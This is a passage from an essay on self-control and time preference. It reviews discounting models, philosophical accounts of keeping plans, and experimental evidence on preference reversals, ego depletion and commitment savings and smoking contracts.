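Adding ice cream to the menu makes her switch from broccoli to yogurt, even though she does not choose the ice cream. If the cost were proportional, the ice cream would lower the value of broccoli and yogurt equally, and she would stay with broccoli. Hammond's party-goer switched in a similar way, but a single maximiser can explain this switch, because the effort of choosing broccoli depends on the other options available.

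The cake experiment does not show that the cost of self-control is convex. As Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge, a proportional cost that rises with mental load would fit the same choices between two desserts, and so would a β that falls with load. They also cite experiments in which one act of self-control seemed to weaken the next, but later replications found little or no such effect.

It is hard to see what the second self adds once the game has become a single maximisation. Fudenberg and Levine accept that the model may describe one self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. The language of selves still has practical value, since it led them to ask what else the long-run self might be busy with. But because both descriptions predict the same choices, those choices cannot show whether there are two selves or one. The case for one self rests on simplicity, since it assumes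 less.

That argument depends on the short-run self never looking ahead, making excuses or waiting for a better moment, which leaves the long-run self with nobody to bargain with. If the part of a person that wants whiskey can think of a reason why New Year's Eve should not count, it can respond to the long-run self's strategy, and the proof no longer applies. The long-run self must also be the same at every date. Fudenberg and Levine note that if each period's long-run self ignored the self-control costs of later periods, the model would turn back into a game between quasi-hyperbolic selves.

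Another single-agent model places the conflict in the agent's attention. In *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions* (2002), Benhabib and Bisin distinguish an automatic process, which responds to temptation, from a controlled process, which keeps a goal in mind. Keeping the goal active has a fixed cost b, and the controlled process takes over only when giving in would set her back by more than b. If b is 5, she gives in to a chocolate that would set her back by 2 but resists a purchase that would set her back by 50. The cost is the same for every temptation and depends on how much else she has to think about, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it rises with the strength of the temptation. Benhabib and Bisin's model fits people who are careful with large sums and careless with small ones, but it fits poorly with someone who refuses a biscuit every weekday and ruins the diet on Saturday.

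### Reasons to keep a plan

In all of these models, whether she resists depends on what she wants at the time. Philosophers of planning think that an earlier decision can itself give her a reason to resist. They have to answer a charge similar to one the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made against some utilitarians. He accused them of rule worship because they would follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. A plan is likewise useful because it serves the person who makes it, so keeping to it when she now thinks something else would serve her better looks like worship of the plan.

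The charge assumes that her present evaluation has priority. Gold (2018), in the talk *Guard against temptation*, traces this principle to Michael Bratman. *Resolution and Resolve* objects that philosophers have taken this way of thinking from rational choice theory without examining it, and need not accept that each moment settles what is rational at that moment. The objection is fair, but rejecting the priority of the present does not by itself give the plan any priority.

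Edward McClennen argues that people who keep their plans do better. His resolute chooser adopts the best plan available and then carries it out because she adopted it, even when she would otherwise prefer to deviate, so she needs no commitment device. If the woman with 120 units to spend over three years were resolute, she could follow the plan of 58, 38 and 24 that her separate selves could not reach. She would keep to it in year 2 because the plan was available only to someone who would keep to it. If she had expected to break it, she would not have saved the extra 2 in year 1.

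But by year 2 the extra money is already hers. By her present weights, keeping to the plan is worth 5.23 and spending 41 of her 62 units is worth 5.24. The 5.19 she would have had without the plan is no longer possible. McClennen has shown that she should want to be a person who keeps such plans, but that doesn't quite show that she should keep this one now. His argument is weaker still for a single choice between 60 and 100. He can point out that a less resolute woman might have paid to have the 60 removed, and would then get 100 minus the fee, which is worse than 100. But when she chooses, the 60 is still on offer, and she prefers it to both.

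In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would get the money before the time came to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. If benefiting from having a plan were enough reason to carry it out, you should drink. Bratman thinks that drinking would be irrational, and he looks for a reason to resist temptation that would not also be a reason to drink the toxin.

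In Bratman's theory, plans are useful because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with themselves. A woman who reconsidered her dinner plans every hour would struggle to arrange to meet anyone. That supports a general habit of leaving decisions alone, but she may still reconsider when she is in front of the burger. Bratman proposes a test of regret for such cases. Someone who sees herself as acting over time cares now about how she will view her choice when the plan is complete. If she would then be glad to have kept to the plan, and would regret having given it up, she has a reason to keep to it. The woman who takes the 60 will probably regret it the next day, but someone who already has the million will not regret pouring the toxin away.

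The regret test avoids the crudest kind of rule worship because it allows an agent to drop a pointless plan. The man who planned on fish and then enjoyed his meat has nothing to regret, so he had no reason to insist on the fish. But the test favours the agent's standpoint at the end of the plan, and coming last doesn't give that standpoint more authority than the one at the start. In year 3, for example, the woman with the savings plan will wish she had spent even less in year 2 than the plan allowed. Bratman can reply that her future regret matters only because she already cares about it. The reason is then her own, but it disappears if she stops caring when she is tempted.

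Richard Holton bases his answer on how reliable the dieter's judgement is. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand contrary desires that the person expects to have, and weakness of will as being too ready to revise resolutions. He distinguishes this from acting against one's better judgement because temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement", in the words Liberman quotes in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, instead of merely overcoming it. The dieter at the dessert cart may sincerely conclude that one slice would do no harm. If she knows that the cart regularly has this effect on her, she has good reason not to reopen the question, much as a pilot in cloud has reason to trust the instruments over a feeling of flying level.

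This answers the charge of rule worship better than McClennen's argument does, provided that her judgement really is worse at the dessert cart. It also means that the friend holding the two rewards can usefully ask whether anything has changed apart from her wanting the 60. If she wants it only because it is now within reach, her resolution was made for exactly this situation. If she needs it for an unforeseen emergency, she should think again. But a tempted person can find a new circumstance on most days, as Ainslie's account of excuses shows, and some resolutions are mistakes that a person recognises only when she has to keep them.

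In *Guard against temptation*, Gold raises two further puzzles for theories on which people should not reconsider their plans: what motivates a person to follow a plan that goes against her current judgement, and how she can rationally form the plan if she can predict that her judgement will shift. Gold (2013) argues in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* that standard decision theory lets the present self control later selves only by changing their incentives or options. Her own solution, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, is to add team reasoning, which comes from a theory of cooperation between people. Someone who reasons as an individual asks what she should do given what the others will do, whereas a team reasoner asks which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part.

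When team reasoning is applied to one life, the group is the person at different times. In the repeated choice between 60 and 100, where separate selves could not cooperate, a woman who reasons as a team sees that waiting every time is better for her over the whole series, and she waits today as her contribution. She need not treat the plan as sacred or refuse to consider the alternative, because she has compared the two patterns as a person who exists over time and chosen the better one.

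This is the most convincing of the four answers when the selves share an interest. It is less clear why she should reason as a team member when the 60 is in front of her. If the wider viewpoint comes and goes, temptation may drive it out, and a self that sees only today's choice makes no mistake in its own reasoning. A team also needs a shared goal. If the woman with 120 units gave every year equal weight, she would spend 40 a year, but her year-1 self would value that plan at 7.38, less than the 7.44 it can get without cooperating. The equal split therefore cannot be justified by saying that every member of the team gains. Gold's theory also starts with temporary agents and explains how they act as one, so it treats unity as something a person achieves, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer assume it from the start.

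### Ainslie's case against the single agent

Ainslie thinks the economists have added a second source of motivation and called it self-control. He reads Gul and Pesendorfer's agent as setting resources aside and later using them to overpower temptation, so that what overcomes the temptation is not one of the motives she weighs. He finds the same fault in Fudenberg and Levine's model, because it is unclear to him what keeps the short-run self from taking control of its own preferences.

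Ainslie's criticism of Gul and Pesendorfer is partly mistaken. In their formula, the woman eats salad because its u + v is 10 and the burger's is 9. No separate will adds anything to the salad's side. Resisting the burger lowers her utility by 5, but that loss doesn't make her choose the salad. The formula does give her morning ranking some weight at noon without explaining where that weight comes from, and Ainslie has a stronger case if this is his complaint. His own theory at least explains the weight by the later rewards she expects to lose if she gives in.

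He also argues that the models measure effort wrongly. He thinks close choices take the most effort, but if the salad's u rises from 10 to 100, the choice is no longer close and the formula still puts the cost of resisting at 5. He compares abstaining confidently to deterring an enemy, and abstaining with effort to fighting one. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that their cost is only what she would pay to have the burger removed, and need not match any feeling of effort. But then a confident ex-smoker should pay as much to avoid cigarettes as a nervous one who finds them equally tempting, which seems unlikely.

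He objects to Benhabib and Bisin, and to philosophers who rely on not reconsidering, by citing William James's description of an effort of will, in which a person keeps both alternatives "steadily held in view" while rejecting one. Looking away from a temptation cannot explain how someone re-examines a plan and still keeps it. Looking away for long is also difficult. Benhabib and Bisin draw on laboratory tasks in which attention has to hold for a fraction of a second, while the prospect of a binge can attract someone for days. These objections are a serious problem for any theory in which people keep to a plan only by not reconsidering it. They have less force against McClennen and Gold, whose agents can consider the 60 as carefully as they like.

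Ainslie suggests that resolute choice may really be bargaining, and says that McClennen had moved towards a bargaining model by 1997. The two are close when a choice will recur, because keeping today's plan also protects one's confidence in later plans. They differ when the woman's later choices are already settled, as the smoker's were in the angel example, because a bargainer then has no reason to wait. A team reasoner would still wait, because a life with one more 100 is better than a life with a 60 instead, and Bratman's planner would wait if she expected to regret taking the 60. Ainslie could say that even an isolated lapse would damage her confidence in her resolutions generally. That may often be true, but if every choice can belong to some wider series, it is very hard to find a case that would distinguish a kept plan from a bargain.

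## Whether reversals show real conflict, separate brain systems or error

The theories described so far agree that people often plan to wait for the larger-later reward and then take the smaller-sooner one, but they disagree about why. A person who does this may have an inborn discount curve that reverses their preference, may have misjudged what the delay was worth, or may simply have been hungry. Some of these explanations imply that the person has several sets of preferences, while others imply a single set that the person expresses badly.

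### A curve found in pigeons

In 1981 Leonard Green and colleagues gave pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain and six seconds of access that began four seconds later. The birds chose the smaller reward when it was almost due, but mostly chose the larger one when they had to decide nearly half a minute ahead. Misunderstood instructions and concern about interest rates can't explain why pigeons switch, so the cause must be simpler.

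Several curves can produce a reversal, so James Mazur tested the shape more directly in 1987. His pigeons chose between a small amount of food after a fixed delay and a larger amount after a delay that he adjusted until they liked both equally. He then changed the fixed delay and repeated the procedure. An exponential discounter will accept the same extra wait for the larger reward however far away the smaller one is. For the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day, the 60 and the 100 are equally good when

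60/(1 + D_S) = 100/(1 + D_L), which gives D_L = (5/3) × D_S + 2/3

where D_S and D_L are the delays to the smaller and larger rewards. If the 60 is available now, she will wait an extra two-thirds of a day for the 100. If the 60 is three days off, she will wait an extra two and two-thirds days. Mazur's pigeons also accepted a longer extra wait when both rewards were further away.

People also reverse their preferences. In 1995, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered subjects real cash and goods, and 34 of the 36 switched to the smaller, earlier reward as the delays to both rewards grew shorter. Ainslie reports that in repeated experiments on animals and humans, a hyperbola described spontaneous choices better than an exponential curve. He takes this agreement between species as a sign that the hyperbolic curve is inborn.

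The main difficulty is that about half of adults make financial choices that fit an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one. Ainslie's reply that they have learned to compensate is plausible for money, since schools and banks teach people about compound interest. But to confirm it, researchers would have to follow children as they grew up and see whether their curves changed shape. Evidence that children are more impatient than adults isn't enough, because an exponential curve can be steep too. Pigeons and people also discount rewards over very different timescales. Grain loses much of its value to a pigeon within seconds, whereas people will wait months for money, so the same formula may describe both species' choices even if the mechanisms differ.

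If Ainslie is right, the woman who plans to take the 100 and then takes the 60 has not misjudged either reward. Her preferences depend on how far away the rewards are, and she really does come to value the 60 more than the 100 as they get closer.

### Asking once and asking twice

Most tests of the curve vary the delays on offer rather than wait for a date to come closer. Yoram Halevy showed in 2015 why this matters by separating three properties that researchers often confuse. A person's preferences are stationary if, on a given day, delaying both rewards equally does not change which one she prefers. They are time invariant if she would give the same answers about the same delays on any other day. They are time consistent if her ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach. Any two imply the third.

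Halevy asked students to choose between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later, then asked them again some weeks later about the same calendar dates. About half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. Among the inconsistent students, about half had stationary preferences. In a group of 100 students with these proportions, testing on a single day would misclassify about 37: about 12 who would keep to their plans would be classed as likely to break them, and 25 who would change their minds would be classed as reliable.

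Those 25 students are hard to explain with any theory that derives reversals from a fixed discount curve. They showed no special preference for immediate money on the first day, so something else must have made them more or less patient by the second. They might have run short of cash or received some, and neither change requires two selves.

The students who looked unreliable but kept to their choices fit another one-agent explanation. *Why wait?* (2026) argues that hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to how rewards grow and the risk of losing them. It also points out that slower growth in a reward affects choices in the same way as faster discounting, so an observer can easily mistake a person's expectations about growth for impatience.

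In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that a sensible person can have a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose she discounts only because a promised reward may disappear before it arrives. The risk is constant, but she doesn't know how high it is. Each possible risk gives an exponential curve. If she thinks higher risks are less likely, following an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging the curves gives exactly 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay.

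But she won't break her plan. With k = 1, she prefers the 100 when the 60 is still a week away. If both rewards are still there after seven days, she has learned that the risk is probably low, and her estimate of k falls from 1 to 1/8. The 100, now a day away, is worth 100/(1 + 1/8), or about 88.9, which is more than the 60 she could take now, so she waits. Uncertainty about risk can explain why her answers on a single day look hyperbolic, but not why people abandon their plans, unless they keep forgetting what they learned from the safe week.

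### How much extra weight the present gets

To measure present bias properly, researchers need to ask people twice how they would divide something they cannot borrow or save. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger did this in 2015 with tedious work. Students transcribed blurred Greek letters and played a simplified version of Tetris. They divided the tasks between two dates a week apart, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they assigned about 9% less work to the earlier date. The researchers estimated β at about 0.9 for work and about 0.97 for money.

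The method they adapted, the convex time budget, lets people split an amount between two dates instead of choosing just one. The experimenter varies how much a person gains by delaying part of the amount. How much she changes her split in response helps to separate her patience from her wish to spread rewards out. The experimenter then estimates β by comparing budgets that include today with budgets that don't.

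Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. Their best overall estimate was 0.95. For money it was between 0.98 and 0.99, depending on the statistical model, and for effort it was between 0.88 and 0.91.

They also found signs that researchers had reported low values of β selectively. Less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, especially in the studies of effort. Two methods of correcting for this still gave 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. A third, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, gave 0.99, and the gap between money and effort fell from 0.09 to about 0.015, too small to distinguish from chance. The 24 estimates from nine studies of effort are too few to show which correction is best. The dataset is even less useful for testing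 Ainslie's claim that adults have unlearned a childhood bias, because only one of the studies with estimates tested children or teenagers.

Studies using money may find so little present bias partly because, as *How Soon is Now?* points out, experimenters often delayed even the earliest payment a little so that it would be no easier to collect than the later one. Imai and colleagues found that β was 0.03 to 0.05 lower in studies that paid people by the end of the session than in studies that paid them later the same day. They also cite work by Augenblick in which putting off an unpleasant task by a few hours removed much of the bias. If the extra weight on the present fades within hours, a model with year-long periods, like those in the saving examples, wrongly applies that weight to the whole current year.

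Even the uncorrected values of β are too close to 1 to produce many of the reversals that these theories were meant to explain. Someone with β = 0.95 and δ = 1 takes the smaller, sooner reward only if the larger one is less than about 5% bigger, so she would never take 60 now over 100 later. O'Donoghue and Rabin expected most people to put off the unpleasant job on 1 April, but that requires a β below 0.875, and the average for effort is slightly higher.

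Many people may have much stronger biases than the average, and laboratory tasks are less tempting than a cigarette. Imai and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes the satisfaction a person gets on one date does not depend on what she gets on another, an assumption that people's choices in these experiments often violate. Still, Augenblick and his colleagues found that people changed their own allocations after only a short wait, so there is some real conflict between a person's preferences on different dates, although the two sets of preferences are nearly the same.

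### Delays that are hard to evaluate

People may instead have ordinary feelings about time but miscalculate how much a delay should reduce a payment's value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. In an ordinary task, a person might value $50 paid in 12 months. In the "atemporal mirror" of that task, she valued an immediate payment of $50 shrunk 12 times by 4%. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64. It doesn't depend on her patience, and she can lose money by giving a different answer.

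People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. Suppose someone is unsure of the arithmetic and keeps her answers towards the middle of the scale. She says $100 shrunk once is worth $85, when the correct answer is $96, and $100 shrunk 84 times is worth $25, when the correct answer is about $3. If each step stood for a month, an economist would conclude that she discounted by 86% a year over one month but by only 18% a year over seven years. She would look strongly hyperbolic, although she was trying to apply the same rate throughout.

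With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirror questions, which involved no delay, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, so 86% of the pattern remained. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror answers, they got β = 0.85. Because those answers involved no delay, this value can only reflect mistakes, though many economists would have read it as strong present bias.

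The same people did both tasks, and those who gave low values in one tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.34). Evidence that doesn't rely on the mirrors supports the same conclusion. Enke and colleagues asked another group how sure they were of their valuations and gave them some of the choices twice. People who were certain and gave the same answer both times showed about a tenth as much hyperbolic decline as the rest. Choices became more hyperbolic when the experimenters wrote the amounts or dates as sums, such as "(6*2/3-3) years", and added a time limit. The choices about delayed money were hypothetical, but a version with real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for only a week, gave similar results.

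In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber find that uncertainty also helps explain why choices look hyperbolic when neither reward is immediate. The β in the quasi-hyperbolic formula cannot explain this, because it applies equally to both rewards.

Critics have focused on a companion study by Oprea, which used mirrors of lotteries instead of delays. Its participants valued a 10% chance of $25 much as they valued 10% of $25 for certain. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. They blame a confusing design. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that among the other 25% the result disappears only in the median and still holds for the average.

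The dispute is about risk, but the mirrors of delayed payments could have the same fault. If people didn't understand what "shrunk 12 times" meant, their answers would reflect the difficulty of the instructions and be poor evidence of how they judge a year's wait. Even if they did understand, two tasks can produce the same curve for different reasons. The findings about uncertainty and inconsistent answers avoid the problem of confusing instructions. They don't entirely avoid the second problem, because people who really are torn between two payments may also feel unsure and answer differently the second time.

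The most important limit comes from the experiment's own test for reversals, which compared a payment today with a later one, then pushed both back by the same four to six months. With the delay added, people's implied annual discount rate fell by about 4 points for both hypothetical money and food vouchers, but rose by nearly 4 in the mirror task. The effect was no stronger among people who felt unsure of their answers, so mistakes do not seem to cause it.

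Complexity therefore explains much of the curve that economists had treated as evidence for reversals, but not the reversals themselves. Where complexity is the cause, a person has one set of preferences but expresses them badly, and Enke and colleagues conclude that policy should aim to reduce such errors instead of respecting them as tastes. Some people appear to want the help. Enke and Graeber report that those who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. But a woman craving a cigarette probably has a different problem, which explaining the arithmetic of delay would not address.

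### Hunger, craving and other visceral factors

In 1996 George Loewenstein proposed that much impulsive behaviour comes from "visceral factors" such as hunger, pain, sexual desire and craving for a drug. A strong visceral factor narrows a person's attention to whatever would relieve it, and people who are not feeling one have trouble imagining how strong it will be. On this account, being near a bakery is tempting mainly because of the smell.

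This explains why people make such different choices about different goods on the same day, which a single discount curve does not. It may also explain the students in Halevy's experiment whose preferences were stationary but whose patience changed between visits, though he did not measure their moods. Arousal can also affect unrelated choices. Bram Van den Bergh and colleagues reported in 2008 that men became more impatient about money after watching videos of women in bikinis or handling bras, but a single result of this kind needs replication before anyone relies on it.

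Ainslie objects that cues signal almost every reward. If the dessert cart makes dessert suddenly more attractive, a regular diner should learn to expect this and value dessert more highly from the start of the evening, so her preferences would no longer reverse. The theory requires the increase in attraction to keep surprising her, yet animals learn the value of food accurately, and many addicts expect their cravings well enough to take precautions.

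The objection is strong if the appetite makes the dessert more enjoyable. A diner who knows she will enjoy it more at nine o'clock should count that pleasure at six, like the man who prefers fish in the afternoon but enjoys meat at dinner. The objection is much weaker if the appetite only makes the dessert harder to refuse. Even if she foresees the appetite perfectly, she may have no reason at six to want what it will make her do. Kent Berridge and colleagues have shown in rats that the second effect can occur without the first. Raising dopamine in part of the brain makes the animals work harder for sugar without increasing the facial reactions that signal enjoyment.

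People influenced by visceral factors such as hunger or craving may have one set of preferences or several. Someone who eats more because she is hungry, and enjoys it, consistently prefers to eat well when she is hungry. An addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys has a motive that conflicts with what he values. Neither description covers everyone who breaks a plan, since people put off tax returns without any bodily urge and choose impatiently between payments that are both months away.

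### Two systems in the scanner

The quasi-hyperbolic formula has a form that almost invites a theory of two brain systems. It can be rewritten as

V = (1 − β) × (value of any immediate reward) + β × (exponential value of all rewards)

One part responds only to the present, and the other weighs all dates patiently. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, an immediate reward of 60 gets 30 from each part, for a total of 60. A reward of 100 tomorrow gets nothing from the first part and 50 from the second.

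In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for these two parts by scanning the brains of students as they chose between gift certificates of different values and delays. Several areas associated with reward and emotion, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was available that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active in all the choices. When an immediate reward was on offer, students with relatively more activity in this second group of areas tended to wait. The researchers concluded that one brain system values immediate rewards and a separate one values rewards in general.

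Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested that conclusion in 2007. Their subjects chose repeatedly between a fixed $20 immediately and a larger amount after a delay that ranged from hours to months. Activity in the first group of areas rose with the size of the later reward and fell with its delay, which should not have happened if those areas valued only immediate rewards. The activity also followed each person's discount curve, falling more steeply with delay in impatient people than in patient ones.

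These areas therefore seem to represent how much a person values an option, whenever it arrives. That would also explain the earlier result, since people usually value an option available today more than one that isn't, and the higher value produces more activity. Kable and Glimcher later found that the same areas tracked value when no immediate reward was available. The strict division into one system for immediate rewards and another for delayed ones has had little support since, although Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia still defended a broader split between affective and deliberative processes in 2015.

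The sides of the prefrontal cortex appear to affect whether people wait. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the left side. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but they rated the attractiveness of immediate and delayed rewards as before. This fits a person failing to act on one set of preferences better than it fits two systems that value things differently. It also resembles Benhabib and Bisin's controlled process, which keeps a goal active and fails when something interferes.

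But finding two brain systems would not have settled how many agents there are. The brain processes colour and movement in partly different areas, and nobody concludes from this that a person contains two observers. For the same reason, Fudenberg and Levine could treat their long-run and short-run selves as subsystems of one person. A scan can show where a valuation takes place, and sometimes which process influences another, but not whether the woman would disown the result.

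### A will that runs out

Some theories explain when people lapse by the state of their self-control, without any change in what they value. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that willpower is like a muscle in that it tires with use and strengthens with practice. In their best-known experiment, from 1998, hungry students sat in a room with freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Those told to eat radishes instead spent about 8 minutes on an unsolvable puzzle afterwards before giving up, compared with about 19 minutes for those allowed the biscuits. Researchers called this effect ego depletion, and a 2010 review of nearly 200 experiments estimated its size at a moderate 0.6 standard deviations.

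The effect shrank in larger tests. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated 23 laboratories, which tested over 2,000 people using the same procedure. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with no effect. Baumeister objected that the tiring task, which involved spotting particular letters in words, was a poor test of his theory. In 2021 a trial led by Kathleen Vohs, his longtime collaborator, reported an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations across 36 laboratories, each of which chose one of two procedures. Some researchers still defend a small effect, but one that is hard to detect even with thousands of participants is unlikely to explain why dieters give in at night.

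Mark Muraven had already reported in 2006 that people who only expected a demanding task showed the same loss of self-control as people who had just finished one. This cast doubt on the idea that people literally run out of a resource, because they can't have used it up on work they haven't begun, though they can decide to save their effort.

Ainslie's objection to the muscle theory does not depend on the experiments. He asks why the same person, on the same day, would have the strength to resist overeating but not smoking. A muscle would also need something to direct it, and the theory does not explain why the person's strongest desire couldn't take it over. On Ainslie's own theory, the person may resist only overeating because she trusts her rule about food but has given up on her rule about cigarettes.

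The failed replications of depletion weaken Fudenberg and Levine's model less than Baumeister's. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, self-control is harder while a person is also remembering a seven-digit number. This requires only that simultaneous tasks compete, not that the first task leaves her weaker after it ends. The depletion trials did not test for such competition, though the evidence for it is also limited, since the original cake experiment was a single study.

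If resisting temptation does not deplete willpower, a person who gives in late in the evening may still have been able to resist. Resisting may have become more boring, or she may have realised that nobody would appreciate it. Ainslie's more recent view is that if people do flag in these experiments, their willingness has fallen rather than their willpower. A student who gives up on an unsolvable puzzle after eight minutes has not failed at self-control, because she has a single set of preferences and they now favour going home.

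## Whether people choose to bind themselves

Most of the models predict that someone who expects to give in to temptation will be willing to limit her own choices beforehand. Economists have tested this prediction by offering people restrictions whose only benefit is to guard against temptation.

### Locking money away

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe an experiment they ran from 2003 to 2004 with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank created a savings account that paid the same 4% interest as its ordinary one, but clients could not withdraw anything until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It offered the account to 710 randomly chosen current and former clients, and 202 (28%) opened one.

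After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer than among clients the bank had left alone, a difference equal to 81% of their average balance before the experiment. But the estimate is imprecise, and part of the effect may have come from the sales visit. A third group had a similar visit without the offer. Savings grew by 288 pesos more in the offer group than in this one, but that difference could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that clients assigned to receive the offer were more likely to increase their savings, by 5.6 percentage points compared with the visit alone. Half of those who opened an account never added to the first deposit of 100 pesos.

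The researchers had also asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27% were more patient in the second choice. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the result was only marginally significant. Among men the difference was small and could easily be chance. About 20% of people were less patient in the second choice, and this did not predict whether they opened an account.

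A locked account also keeps money away from relatives. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that being offered such an account led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that keeping money from relatives explained who signed up, because married women were no more likely to sign up than single women, and wives already held the money in most local households.

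A later experiment makes the family explanation more plausible. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) had another Philippine bank offer 219 people an account with the same terms, and 42% accepted. People who faced strong claims on their money from others were more likely to accept, while her measures of present bias did not predict acceptance. Locking up money to keep it from relatives does not involve a conflict with oneself.

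### Staking money and losing it

A contract to stop smoking is harder to explain by family pressure. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had bank staff approach smokers in the street and offer some of them an account that paid no interest. Smokers would deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank would return all the money if they passed and give it to charity if they failed or did not take the test. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed. By the end, they had deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months, and 66% of them lost it.

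The offer still seemed to help. A year after the offer, when no money was at stake, the researchers gave surprise tests to everyone they could find. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what is assumed about people who were not tested. Fewer than a fifth of the control group passed.

The contract itself can't easily account for all of this. Among smokers tested after a year in the largest wave of the experiment, 24% of those who had signed passed, compared with 18% of those who had declined and 14% of the control group. Since so few signed, most of the gap between the offered group and the control group came from people who had turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more possible. The gap may also be partly due to chance. Either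 way, the experiment is weaker evidence that binding oneself works than its headline result suggests.

In John's main experiment, all participants first made a savings plan, and a bank then offered 423 of them an account that made the plan binding. Those who accepted chose their own penalty for defaulting and had to deposit a fixed amount every week or two. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and gave the penalty to charity. Of the 114 who accepted, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55%) defaulted. Nearly half of the defaulters lost everything they had put into the account.

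| Offer | Accepted | Average effect of the offer | Did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 411 pesos more saved after a year | 50% made no second deposit |
| Locked account (John) | 42% | 148 pesos more saved by the goal date | 79% made no second deposit |
| Fixed deposits with a penalty (John) | 27% | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date | 55% defaulted |
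| Deposit staked on quitting smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass after a year | 66% failed and lost the deposit |

In John's experiment, 35 of the 63 defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit. Bad luck does not explain this, because people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week, which would have spread the defaults over the whole period. 80% of clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed, and John thinks many of them underestimated how large a penalty they would need.

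The choice between 60 now and 100 a day later shows how this can happen. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the woman needs an immediate fine of more than 10 to stop her from taking the 60. If she knows this, she sets the fine at 11 and waits for the 100. If she is completely naive, she expects to wait anyway, sets no fine and ends up with the 60. But suppose she thinks her β is 0.55. She then expects to value the 100 at 55 when the time comes, so she sets a fine of 6, which looks sufficient. But when the time comes she values the 100 at 50, takes the 60 and pays the fine. She is left with 54, which is 6 less than if she were completely naive.

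John's data fit this account. People whose choices reversed and who also reported strong temptation were less likely to accept the contract, and those who did accept chose larger penalties. But the evidence on penalties comes from only 109 people, and John also found that clients with little say over household spending defaulted more often. Some of them may have defaulted because they misjudged their husbands, not their own willpower.

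### Why people refuse

Most people in these experiments declined to be bound, perhaps because they were naive about their future behaviour. Over half of the smokers said they would quit within six months, which was far too optimistic judging by the control group. Someone that confident might see no reason to stake money on quitting. Yet 74% of those who signed expected to quit in that time, compared with 48% of those who declined. This may be because a smoker who is sure he will quit expects to get his money back.

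Other smokers did not want to quit when they were offered the contract. About 73% of those who received the offer wanted to stop at some point, but only 18% wanted to stop now. If a smoker who means to quit in two years turns down a six-month contract, his refusal doesn't show whether he is procrastinating or simply prefers to smoke for two more years.

People can also refuse to bind themselves because they value flexibility. Suppose the woman knows that she will take the 60 unless someone removes it. Binding herself gains her 40 on an ordinary day. But if an emergency makes immediate help worth 300 to her, having to wait for the 100 leaves her 200 worse off. She should refuse to be bound if the chance of an emergency is above one in six, even though she predicts her own weakness perfectly. This worry is realistic for poor savers. In John's sample, 45% reported at least one emergency within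 six months. The bank in the first experiment allowed early withdrawals for medical emergencies, but only with a hospital bill.

Take-up also depends on practical details. When the bank sent someone to collect the smokers' deposits each week, 12% signed up, compared with 4% when they had to take the money to a branch themselves. The collector may have appealed to them because the visits were convenient or because they added pressure. The take-up rate of 11% therefore doesn't measure the share of smokers who have a far-sighted self that wants control.

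### Why people accept

High take-up of commitment contracts is weaker evidence that people want to bind themselves if they also accept contracts that work against their aims. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this with gym visits in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. They offered people contracts that penalised them for going too little and had no financial upside. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer visits.

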